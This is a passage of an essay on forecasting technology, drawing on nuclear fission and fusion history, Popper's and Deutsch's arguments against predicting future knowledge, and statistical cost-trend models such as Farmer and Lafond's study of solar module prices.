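In his open letter to Smalley, Drexler compared his studies to calculations about nuclear chain reactions made before the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The comparison is useful because both the main forecasts and what happened are on record.

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed 25 years of work on turning one element into another. According to *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he warned anyone who hoped for power from the process that such expectations were "the merest moonshine". He had good reason, because physicists at the time changed nuclei by firing particles at them, and nearly all the particles missed. Each hit might release energy, but the apparatus used far more.

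Accounts differ on what Rutherford ruled out. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he stressed that he was speaking of "the means at present at our disposal" and of present knowledge. With that condition, the forecast was correct. But an editors' note to Szilard (1968), *Reminiscences*, quotes a biography in which he also says, wrongly and without that condition, that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy on a commercial scale.

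Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the talk in a London newspaper. While crossing a street, he thought of a way round the problem of particles missing the nucleus. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would produce the neutrons needed to keep it going. One reaction would lead to two, then four, then eight, and after 80 doublings to about 10²⁴, enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

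Szilard's forecast was conditional because he did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. By the spring of 1934 he had applied for a patent that set out the laws of such a reaction, including the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain one. He suspected beryllium, because its nucleus appeared to be heavier than the pieces into which it might break, and the surplus mass would be released as energy. The pieces are in fact heavier, by about 0.02%. The difference is so small that a slight error in the published mass of helium, one of the pieces, had reversed the comparison.

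Szilard then wanted to test all 92 elements one by one, but couldn't interest other physicists. His patent application had named uranium and thorium as elements with enough surplus mass to break apart. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons that same year and split some of its nuclei, but thought they had made new, heavier elements.

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium nucleus is little more than half as heavy as a uranium nucleus. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei had split in two, and that each split released about 200 million electronvolts, compared with about 4 electronvolts from burning a carbon atom.

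No margin of safety could have made up for this missing fact in 1933. Rutherford and Szilard knew the same physics, but Szilard stated exactly what would have to be true for Rutherford to be wrong. Szilard could not have given a well-founded probability that it was true.

Even after the discovery of fission, experts disagreed about the odds of a chain reaction. In early 1939 nobody had yet shown that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to sustain one. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi about the possibility. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" When pressed, he called it a remote possibility, and when pressed again, he put it at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that people may die of it.

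Within weeks, experiments in New York and Paris found that each fission released about two neutrons or more. (The modern figure for uranium-235 with slow neutrons is 2.4.) Fermi led the team that started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, less than four years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment. Nuclear power later supplied 20% of the electricity in the United States (Hess, 2012, *First-hand recollections of the first self-sustaining chain reaction*).

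### Frisch and Peierls: a large error and a larger margin

A reactor can use natural uranium, but a practical bomb needs uranium that is mostly uranium-235, the lighter form that makes up 0.7% of the natural metal. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, estimated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need.

Neutrons arise throughout a sphere of uranium but escape through its surface, so a larger sphere loses a smaller share of them. Frisch and Peierls calculated that the chain reaction would grow if the radius exceeded about 0.8 times the mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before it splits a nucleus. This distance is

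λ = 1/(nσ),

where n is the number of nuclei in each cubic centimetre and σ is the cross-section, the effective target area that each nucleus presents. Nobody had measured σ for fast neutrons in pure uranium-235. They assumed 10⁻²³ cm², which gave a mean free path of 2.6 cm, a critical radius of 2.1 cm and a critical mass of about 600 grams.

The true critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kg, so the estimate was too low by a factor of about 80. The real cross-section is roughly an eighth of the one they assumed, but the critical radius is only about four times theirs, partly because many collisions deflect a neutron without splitting a nucleus, which keeps the neutron inside the metal for longer. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, so a fourfold error in the radius makes the mass wrong by a factor of 64. They had also assumed too low a density, which accounts for most of the remaining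 error.

Their conclusion that an aircraft could carry such a bomb was still correct. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima contained 64 kg of enriched uranium and weighed about 4.4 tonnes complete, which a B-29 bomber could lift. The conclusion required only that the bomb weigh less than an aircraft's maximum load, so it could hold despite an error of a factor of 80.

The same error mattered much more for predicting the bomb's cost and date. Engineers had to separate uranium-235 from the almost identical uranium-238, and needing 80 times as much meant building far larger factories. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, most of which was spent on plants for separating uranium and making plutonium. A forecaster in 1940 who correctly predicted that the bomb would work could still have badly underestimated what it would take to build.

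### Castle Bravo: an omitted process

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million, two and a half times as much.

The fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, which then fuses with the deuterium. About 40% of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6. The other 60% was lithium-7, which the designers treated as almost inert. In fact a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 apart:

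⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n.

This reaction also makes tritium, and it releases a neutron to replace the one it absorbs. The extra tritium fueled more fusion, which released more fast neutrons, and those split more of the uranium in the casing. Fission in the casing produced about two-thirds of the total energy and most of the radioactive fallout.

Fallout reached people on Rongelap and other inhabited atolls. It also reached the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the declared danger zone. The boat's radio operator died that September.

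Any of the designers could have written down the lithium-7 reaction from existing theory, and physicists could have measured in a laboratory how often it happens. The designers left it out of their calculations because they thought it didn't matter. A safety margin is usually a percentage added to a calculated result, so its size depends on the errors that designers already suspect.

The direction of the error matters too. Drexler's method gives lower bounds, and by that standard the Bravo forecast succeeded, because the bomb was at least as powerful as its designers had claimed. The islanders needed an upper bound, which is much harder to find because designers have to list everything a device might do, not just one thing it can do.

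The calculated yields were also far off for other tests in the same series. Castle Romeo, later in March, also contained a large amount of lithium-7 and released 11 million tonnes, compared with the 4 million originally predicted. In April, Castle Koon released 0.11 million instead of the expected 1 million because its fusion stage failed to ignite properly.

### Fusion: unsolved engineering

In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha made the most famous forecast about fusion power. As president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, he predicted that people would find a way to control the release of fusion energy "within the next two decades", or by 1975.

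Unlike Rutherford, he made his forecast when physicists already knew the basic facts. They knew that fusion powers the Sun and which fuel reacts most easily, and American hydrogen bombs had released fusion energy on Earth. The same year, the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions a reactor would have to meet.

Take a gas of deuterium and tritium so hot that its electrons have come loose, which is called a plasma. Let n be the number of nuclei per cubic metre, half of each kind, and let T be the temperature in energy units. Each fusion releases 17.6 million electronvolts, but neutrons carry most of this out of the plasma. Only the share carried by helium nuclei, E_α = 3.5 million electronvolts, stays to keep the plasma hot. The heating per cubic metre is therefore

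(n²/4)⟨σv⟩E_α,

where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. The plasma holds thermal energy of 3nT per cubic metre and loses it over a time τ, the confinement time. For the plasma to heat itself, the heating must be at least as large as the loss, 3nT/τ, so

nτ ≥ 12T/(⟨σv⟩E_α).

At about 170 million °C, the right-hand side is roughly 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. This version ignores the energy the plasma radiates away. A machine that holds a thin plasma with magnets, at 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, must keep its heat in for about two seconds. A laser can compress the fuel to a hundred billion times that density, and then a ten-billionth of a second is enough.

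Lawson's condition plays the same role for fusion as Szilard's did for fission, and the two look about equally simple on paper, but Lawson's has been much harder to meet. Fermi's reactor was a stack of graphite blocks and uranium at ordinary temperatures. It only had to be large and pure enough, and his team could measure how close they were as they added each layer. A plasma at 170 million degrees leaks and twists in ways that depend on the details of the machine, and whenever physicists suppressed one kind of leak, they tended to find another.

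These difficulties did not refute the calculation, and most physicists still thought controlled fusion was possible. But in 1955 nobody could know how many difficulties there would be or how long they would take to overcome. In 1997, 22 years after Bhabha's date, the Joint European Torus, a magnetic machine in England, produced a record 16 megawatts of fusion power, but it needed 24 megawatts of heating to do so.

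The National Ignition Facility in California tried the other route to fusion. It focuses 192 laser beams on a small metal cylinder. The cylinder fills with X-rays, which crush a pellet of fuel inside it. The facility's managers aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. They had far better tools than Bhabha, including detailed computer simulations that indicated the laser was powerful enough. They missed the goal by a wide margin, and the pellets produced much less energy than the simulations had predicted.

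Researchers later traced part of the shortfall to features that had looked trivial, such as the plastic film that held the pellet in place. The film was less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick but disturbed the implosion. In this case, omitted processes are hard to distinguish from unsolved engineering. The Bravo designers left out one reaction and discovered it in a single test, whereas researchers at the laser facility had many small omissions to find and fix, each of which took months or years of experiments.

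On 5 December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules. This met the facility's definition of ignition, which is more fusion energy out than laser energy in, but it came ten years after the deadline. By April 2025 the best shot had released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of about 4.

A power station must meet a harder condition. If its laser turns a fraction η_L of the electricity it draws into light, and its turbines turn a fraction η_e of the fusion energy into electricity, then the gain G must satisfy

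η_L × G × η_e > 1

before there is any power to sell. In the 2022 experiment the laser drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so η_L was about 0.7%. With turbines at 40%, the gain would have to be about 370. A modern laser with an efficiency of 10% would bring this down to 25, but the station would also have to fire several times a second, and the facility fires about 400 times a year.

In 2026, 51 years after Bhabha's date, no fusion plant was supplying electricity to a grid. ITER, the large international magnetic fusion machine under construction in France, is not due to run on deuterium and tritium until 2039, according to the schedule its managers published in 2024. Even then it will be an experiment, without turbines to generate electricity.

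## Whether new knowledge can be predicted at all

Bhabha's date for fusion power was wrong largely because nobody in 1955 knew what physicists would learn about plasmas over the following decades. A better date would have required some of that knowledge in advance, and Popper argued that no rational method can supply it. If he was right, this limits every forecast of a technology that still depends on a discovery.

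### Popper's argument

Popper's target was historicism, his name for theories that claim to find laws of history and use them to foretell its next stages. His main example was Marxism, which held that capitalism must collapse and give way to socialism. He set out the argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. Its five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, reconstructs, are roughly these:

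1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history that yields predictions in the way theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

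Popper thought the second step was convincing by itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had known how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957.

McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who expected population to outrun the food supply and cause mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the farming of his day and could not know what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. But he did assume that farmers would not learn enough to keep up. Every long-range forecast contains some assumption about future knowledge, even if it is unstated.

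### Why a predictor can't get ahead of itself

Popper admitted that his remark about tomorrow's knowledge was not a proof. He published a fuller argument in *The Open Universe* (1982), although Takács traces it back to his early papers on indeterminism in physics. It concerns a predictor, either a scientist or a calculating machine, that tries to work out its own future results. A simplified version goes like this:

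1. Suppose that a machine will reach some result at midnight, and that at noon someone asks it to predict the result.
2. The machine could simulate its own work step by step. But if each simulated step takes at least one real step, the simulation can't finish before midnight.
3. The machine could instead find a shortcut. But then it has the result early, so it has made the discovery and is no longer predicting it.

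Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 takes 99 additions. A pupil who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 gets 5,050 at once. She can predict the total before a classmate who is still adding reaches it, but she already knows the answer, so it is no longer future knowledge for her.

Popper extended the argument to societies by treating scientists who exchange results as one large predictor. He concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

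Prediction faces a further obstacle when a forecast can affect what it is about. A short computer program could take as input a forecast of whether it will print 0 or 1, then print the other digit. The program follows fixed rules, yet no forecast given to it can be correct. An onlooker who sees someone type in "1" can still correctly predict "0", as long as nobody enters that prediction into the program.

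Takács uses Popper's argument to conclude that scientific determinism contradicts itself. This follows only if determinism is defined, as Popper defined it, to include the claim that someone inside the world could calculate everything in advance. The contrary program shows that fixed laws don't guarantee that anyone could do this.

The abstract of *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) states his conclusion more narrowly, as the claim that nobody can "completely" predict the growth of knowledge "from within the world". This does not rule out incomplete predictions, or predictions by someone outside the group making the discovery.

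### The wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed an example of Popper's that doesn't depend on computing time. One person in the Old Stone Age predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that he has just invented the wheel, so nobody is going to invent it later.

MacIntyre limited the claim to radically new concepts. He did not count the flying machines in Jules Verne's novels as a counterexample, since anyone who knows what birds and machines are can combine the two ideas. He also distinguished predictions based on good reasons from lucky guesses.

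The Stone Age forecaster could still have predicted that within ten years someone would find a way to move a heavy load over flat ground with half as many people. This describes the invention by what it does, so he could have said it without any idea of a wheel. MacIntyre himself used a similar distinction in discussing a chess player who knows that he and his twin always make the same move in the same position. If the twin faced this position yesterday, the player can predict that he will make "the same move as my brother", but he can't yet predict whether he will move the knight or the bishop. A discovery can likewise be predictable under one description but not another.

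The logician Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether the statement has a proof. In a separate argument, MacIntyre inferred from this that no program could predict which open problems mathematicians would solve within ten years. His conclusion doesn't follow, because a forecaster doesn't need to be right about every statement. A program could pick out some promising problems and be right about 80% of them without contradicting Church's theorem.

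### Predicting that a question will be answered

Popper's second step is much weaker against forecasts that a question will be answered than against forecasts of the answer. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. Mathematicians can likewise discuss whether anyone will prove the Riemann hypothesis without having a proof.

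The Human Genome Project offers a stricter test, because its planners gave a date. They began in 1990 and expected to read the roughly 3 billion letters of human DNA in 15 years. In April 2003, two years early, they announced that they had finished. Geneticists did much worse at predicting what they would find. In a betting pool that opened in 2000, their guesses for the number of human genes ranged from about 26,000 to more than 150,000. The current count of protein-coding genes is about 20,000, below the lowest guess.

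Sometimes a theory implies that an experiment will teach people something new. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, physicists knew that their theory without the Higgs boson, a particle proposed in 1964, gave probabilities above 100% for certain collisions at very high energies. That is impossible, so either the Higgs boson existed or something else had to keep the probabilities from exceeding 100%. The collider was powerful enough to look for both. Physicists therefore had good reason to expect a discovery before they knew what it would be, and in 2012 they found the Higgs boson.

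They had also described the particle 48 years in advance. This too is consistent with Popper's argument, since the idea already existed in 1964 and only the evidence was missing. Szilard was in a similar position in 1934, when he had the idea of a chain reaction but nobody knew of an element that would sustain it.

A reader's summary of a talk by the physicist David Deutsch, *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, gives another example. A person who could predict every move of a strong chess program would have to play at least as well as the program. A weaker player can still predict that the program will win. The player's confidence comes from the program's record, but a field of research that has never solved a comparable problem has no such record.

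A Mises Wire article makes a more basic objection. Popper defined future knowledge as what people will know later but don't know now, so it is true by definition that nobody has it now. That doesn't prove any such knowledge is coming, just as a teacher can't prove that his pupils will fail some questions by pointing out that they can't know the answers they don't know. The objection is logically correct but does little to weaken Popper's argument in practice, because he needs only the premise that unforeseen discoveries will probably keep influencing history, which the article accepts. His argument then depends on evidence that discoveries will continue, so it is not the "strictly logical" refutation he claimed.

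### Predicting other people's discoveries

The pupil with the formula could predict her classmate's result because she already knew it. The same thing happens between countries. Anyone who had read the paper Tsiolkovskiy published in Russia could have predicted much of what Goddard would work out in the United States.

Fully understanding a discovery isn't enough to predict when someone else will make it, though. American officials knew exactly how to build an atomic bomb when they tried to predict the first Soviet one. On 20 September 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, but the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb on 29 August.

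MacIntyre thought that outside observers face a further difficulty, because an observer may be able to predict someone else's decisions but not his own future decisions, which may affect that person. The more involved the observer is with the people he is watching, the greater the difficulty. It would be slight for a historian secretly watching Goddard from abroad, but serious for a government trying to forecast research that it funds.

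When knowledge is new to everyone, a forecaster has no one better informed to consult. For example, a forecaster can't ask another civilisation how long it took to develop fusion power.

### Deutsch on prophecy and probability

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing at Oxford, extends Popper's argument. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he uses "prediction" for a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, and "prophecy" for any claim to know what nobody can yet know. The date of an eclipse is a prediction, while a statement about the world economy in 2200 is a prophecy, because that economy will depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

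In Walker's *Against Bayesianism*, an interview, Deutsch gives the example of someone forecasting energy production in 1900. The forecaster could not have included nuclear power, because nobody knew that radioactivity could be a source of energy. Even if he had somehow been told that nuclear power was coming, he would not have foreseen the environmental movement that turned people against it. He might have concluded that nuclear power would replace fossil fuels by the middle of the century and prevent global warming.

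Deutsch is right about the details, but people foresaw nuclear energy in outline early on. By 1903 physicists had measured the heat that radium gives off, and the chemist Frederick Soddy was soon writing about the energy stored in atoms. In 1914 H. G. Wells published a novel, inspired by Soddy's work, that featured atomic power and atomic bombs. Soddy and Wells had some physical grounds for thinking that the energy was there, but they had no way to know whether it could be released, or that fission would be the way to do it.

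Deutsch also thinks it makes no sense to put probabilities on such futures. According to the summary of his talk, he argued that people don't know the possible outcomes, the steps that lead to them or the choices they will have on the way. In the interview Walker relates this to the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between "small worlds", where a person can consider all the possibilities before acting, and "large worlds", where some of them come to light only later. Savage thought the standard theory of decisions, which weighs each outcome by its probability, was sensible only in small worlds.

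A forecaster doesn't always need a list of the possibilities, however. The question "Will someone publish a proof of this conjecture within ten years?" has only two answers, and between them they cover every way in which events could turn out, including ways that nobody has thought of. She can base the probability on past cases. Suppose that mathematicians have solved about 2% of the open problems of a certain kind each year. If that rate continues, the chance that they solve a particular one within ten years is

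1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

This calculation uses nothing about the content of the proof. If she makes many such forecasts, other people can also check her calibration.

Deutsch's objection is stronger against the assumption that the rate will continue, because a new method, which would itself be new knowledge, could raise the rate tenfold. It is also hard to choose past cases to compare with a problem unlike any that people have solved before. Both difficulties make the 18% very uncertain, and for some questions they may leave a forecaster with almost no basis for an estimate, but they don't make every probability meaningless.

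Another complaint in the summary is that Deutsch accuses forecasters of systematic pessimism. If nobody can know anything about future knowledge, it is hard to see how he could know the direction of their errors. The complaint is fair, because knowing that people tend to underestimate future discoveries means knowing something about those discoveries.

### How much of the future depends on new knowledge

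Popper's first step is the easiest to accept, but how strongly new knowledge influences events varies greatly between subjects. It can affect even the motions of bodies in space. Deutsch points out that a prediction of the orbit of Mars will be correct only if nothing intervenes. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbited a larger one every 11 hours 55 minutes, and shortened each orbit by about half an hour. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted that from the law of gravity. People have no comparable way to move Mars, so discoveries will not affect its orbit over the next decade, though they could affect energy prices.

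*Predictions* (2009), a post on the philosophy-of-social-science blog Understanding Society, lists forecasts that its author thought defensible in January 2009. Three were that unemployment in Michigan would exceed 10% within six months, that more coalition soldiers would become casualties in Afghanistan in 2009 than in 2008, and that Governor Rod Blagojevich of Illinois would leave office within six months. All three came true, and the state senate removed Blagojevich only two weeks later. The post also predicted that Germany would lead the world in solar energy research by 2020, but by then China was publishing the most. That forecast was the only one about future knowledge, but it also covered 11 years instead of at most one, so we cannot tell which difference made it fail.

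Popper accepted that some predictions about society are possible. In the same preface he wrote that economists can test their theories by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. Elsewhere in the book he distinguished prophecies, such as a forecast that a typhoon is coming, from technological predictions, such as the statement that a shelter must be built a certain way to survive one. He allowed that a prophecy could be scientific, so his use of the word is broader than Deutsch's. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human understanding, on the border between Popper's two categories.

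Some of Popper's admirers have overlooked his exception. Brett Hall, who hosts a podcast on Deutsch's ideas, wrote that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, replied that they can't all be wrong, because if it is wrong to predict that a landlord will get upset when a tenant stops paying rent, it must be right to predict that he won't. This proves that some predictions about people come true, but not that anyone can tell which ones beforehand. Tenants make this prediction all the time and are nearly always right, which is better evidence that some behaviour can be predicted. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, also held that the critique goes too far in places.

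Masrani's example of a legitimate forecast is one that the economist Javier Milei made before he became president of Argentina. Milei wrote that if the government lifted its currency controls without a very strong boost to confidence, inflation would rise to about 150%, or to 450% in a worse case. His government lifted most of the controls in April 2025, when annual inflation was below 50%, and inflation continued to fall. This doesn't refute the forecast, because Milei can reply that confidence had risen. A conditional forecast is a good test of a theory only if people can agree on whether the condition held.

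People may also react to forecasts about them. McDonough argues that Marx weakened his own prediction by publishing it, since capitalists could then correct the faults he described in their system. Popper called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the myth in which a prophecy brings about what it foretells. McDonough thinks that Popper's argument succeeds against Marx, who claimed his theory was scientific, but fails against the German writer Oswald Spengler, who relied on intuition about the rise and decline of cultures. Spengler escapes the second step of Popper's argument, which mentions only rational and scientific methods, but he does so by giving up the kind of evidence that would let anyone else judge whether his intuition was reliable.

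### What a forecaster can still work out

The argument rules out reasoned forecasts of ideas that nobody has had yet. It doesn't affect exploratory engineering, whose conclusions follow from known laws. A later discovery might replace those laws, but the new ones must still agree with everything the old ones got right. For example, Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but the two predict almost the same orbit for Mercury.

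Discoveries overturn forecasts that something can't be done more often than forecasts that it can, because ruling out a device means ruling out every way of building it, including methods nobody has thought of yet. If Rutherford meant that nobody would ever get useful power from the nucleus, he was making a claim about everything physicists would ever learn.

A forecaster can also estimate how fast a field is moving, but she can't work out an arrival date unless she knows how far it has to go. The genome planners knew they had about 3 billion letters to read, so they could compare their progress with the total. Hanson had no such total when he guessed how far researchers had come towards Drexler's nanotechnology, because nobody had yet discovered some of the problems that remained.

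## Cost and performance trends: forecasting without a theory

A company waiting for solar panels to halve in price knows how far the price has to fall. If it also has a record of past prices, it can estimate how long that will take. It needs some reason to think that prices will keep falling at about the same rate, but it doesn't need a theory of why they fall.

The best-known regularity of this kind is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. People now also use the name for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year. If the cost today is p₀, the cost after t years is

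p = p₀e^(μt),

where μ is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. With μ = −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year and halves in about seven years.

Wright's law predicts cost from production instead of time. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published it in 1936 after studying the cost of aircraft. Each time the total number of units ever made doubles, the cost of one unit falls by the same percentage. If that percentage is 20%, an aircraft that costs $100,000 when the factory has built 1,000 of them will cost $80,000 after 2,000 and $64,000 after 4,000. If the factory stops work for ten years, Wright's law predicts no change in cost, while Moore's law predicts that it will keep falling.

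### A random walk with drift

The obvious way to use Moore's law is to plot the logarithm of past costs, draw the best straight line through the points and extend it. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used a slightly different model. They wrote y for the natural logarithm of the cost and assumed that each year

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock that averages zero and has standard deviation K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If a shortage of silicon made solar panels 20% more expensive than the trend, someone extending the straight line would expect the price to return to the line, but someone using the random walk would project the average change from the higher price. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially for the near future.

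It also lets a forecaster calculate how large her errors are likely to be. Suppose she has records of m yearly changes and wants to know the cost τ years from now. She takes the average of the past changes, μ̂, as her estimate of the drift, and predicts that y will change by μ̂τ. It will actually change by μτ plus the sum of τ new shocks, so her error is

(μ − μ̂)τ + (n₁ + n₂ + ... + n_τ).

The second part comes from future shocks. The variances of independent shocks add up, so this part has a variance of K²τ. The first part arises because past shocks have misled her about the slope. An average of m changes has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives K²τ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total variance is

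K²(τ + τ²/m).

The error from future shocks and the error from misjudging the slope are equal when the forecaster looks as many years ahead as she has data for. Beyond that, the slope error is larger. A longer record reduces the slope error but not the error from future shocks.

Transistor prices in the data had a drift of −0.50, which is a fall of about 39% a year, and K was 0.24. A forecaster with 20 years of such prices would expect the price to fall over the next 10 years by a factor of e^(0.50 × 10), or about 148. The variance is 0.24² × (10 + 10²/20) = 0.864, so the standard deviation is 0.93, which corresponds to a factor of e^0.93, or about 2.5. The price therefore has roughly a two-in-three chance of falling by a factor of between 59 and 375.

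That seemingly wide range implies a fairly precise date. Since y falls by 0.50 a year, an error of 0.93 corresponds to a little under two years. If she instead asked when transistors would be 148 times cheaper, her answer would be ten years from now, give or take about two.

This simple version understates the uncertainty for two reasons. It treats each year's shock as independent of the last, but a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, which statisticians call autocorrelation. It also treats K as known, although the forecaster has to estimate it from the same short record. Farmer and Lafond corrected for the first problem by carrying a fraction θ of each year's shock into the next. With the value they settled on, 0.63, the factor of 2.5 in the transistor example becomes about 3.5. For the second, they replaced the normal distribution with Student's t distribution,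 which gives large errors a higher probability. This second correction is slight with 20 years of data, but with only five it doubles the expected squared error.

### The hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond tested the model with hindcasts, which are forecasts of past events made using only the data available before them. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from chemicals and computer hardware to beer and milk. They dropped 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, and tested the model on the other 53.

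For each technology, they took six consecutive years of costs, forecast every later year in the record up to 20 years ahead, then moved forward a year and did it again. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the size the model predicted for it, so they could pool errors for a volatile product like the transistor with errors for a steady one like milk. If the model was right, the scaled errors should all follow a single t distribution.

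The forecast errors matched the formula only after the correction for autocorrelation. They grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts, but without the correction the predicted squared errors were only about half as large as the real ones. With θ = 0.63 the errors fitted the t distribution well enough to pass a statistical test, but the researchers had chosen 0.63 because it matched the errors. When they estimated θ from the individual cost records and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, and the distribution based on that value failed the test. Fitting one number to more than 6,000 forecasts is a small adjustment, but it means the hindcasts were not a wholly independent test of how wide the error bands should be.

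The choice of technologies is a bigger problem. Farmer and Lafond used each product's whole record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster partway through that record could not have done. The hindcasts therefore show how accurate the method is for technologies that keep improving, but not how often promising technologies stop improving. Costs also tended to fall more slowly than forecast at horizons of more than 11 years, though few records were long enough to test this.

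### Solar modules since 2013

The same paper forecast future prices for solar modules, the panels without their mountings and wiring, and people can now check that forecast. Modules cost $0.82 per watt of peak capacity in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. They gave a chance of about 5% that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. For 2025, their formula gives a median price of about $0.25 in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from $0.05 to about $1.27.

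Modules cost about $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025, according to PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026), which summarises an annual industry survey. That is a little under $0.07 in 2013 dollars. The price had fallen about twelvefold, while the median forecast was a little over threefold. The price was still within the 95% range, but under the model, a price that low had only about a 5% chance. A single miss of this size does not show that the model was badly calibrated.

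Part of the fall may also be temporary, because prices can fall further than costs. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency, describes a glut in which Chinese manufacturers often sold modules for close to or less than what they cost to make. Module prices then rose by 5% to 14% in the first quarter of 2026.

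The result also depends on which price is compared with the forecast. *Winter 2025 Solar Industry Update* (Feldman, Zuboy and colleagues, 2025) puts the global spot price at $0.09 in December 2024, but American buyers paid an average of $0.29 in the third quarter of that year. That is about $0.22 in 2013 dollars, fairly close to the median forecast of $0.27 for 2024. The standard historical series, Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), joins three sources and uses European market prices from 2010 onward. For a fair test, a forecaster should name the price series in advance.

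### Solar, coal and nuclear power

The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use two years later, on the satellite Vanguard I. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond report that by 2013 the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330. Over roughly the same period, the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States rose by a factor of two or three.

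Physicists understood both devices well, but that didn't help them predict these costs. For several decades, expert forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Reactor physics correctly described the chain reaction, but it did not cover construction delays or changing safety rules.

The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has hardly any long-term trend. Over 150 years it rose and fell by a factor of about three and ended near its 1890 level. This limits how cheap electricity from coal can become. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost, so even if power stations were free, the electricity would still cost 40% as much as it does now. Doubling the stations' efficiency would be a major advance, but it would only halve the fuel bill. The price of solar modules has historically halved about every seven years.

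Farmer and Lafond also calculated when solar modules would become cheaper than a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose cost had no trend. With solar costs falling 10% a year, closing the threefold gap takes ln 3/0.10, or about 11 years, so solar had an even chance of being cheaper by 2024. They could also calculate the probability that it would be cheaper by any other year.

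Modules account for only part of the cost of solar electricity. In the countries that Dardour and colleagues examined, modules and inverters (which convert the current for the grid) made up on average 35% of the cost of installing a solar farm in 2025. The rest went on items such as mountings, labour and permits. Electricity from new solar farms cost about $44 per megawatt-hour that year, almost the same as in 2024, even though modules had become cheaper in Europe.

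### Is it time or production that lowers costs?

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested Wright's law with the same kind of hindcast on 51 technologies. (An experience curve is a cost curve that follows Wright's law.) The test used each industry's actual later production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Even with this advantage, the forecasts from Wright's law were only slightly better than those from Moore's law.

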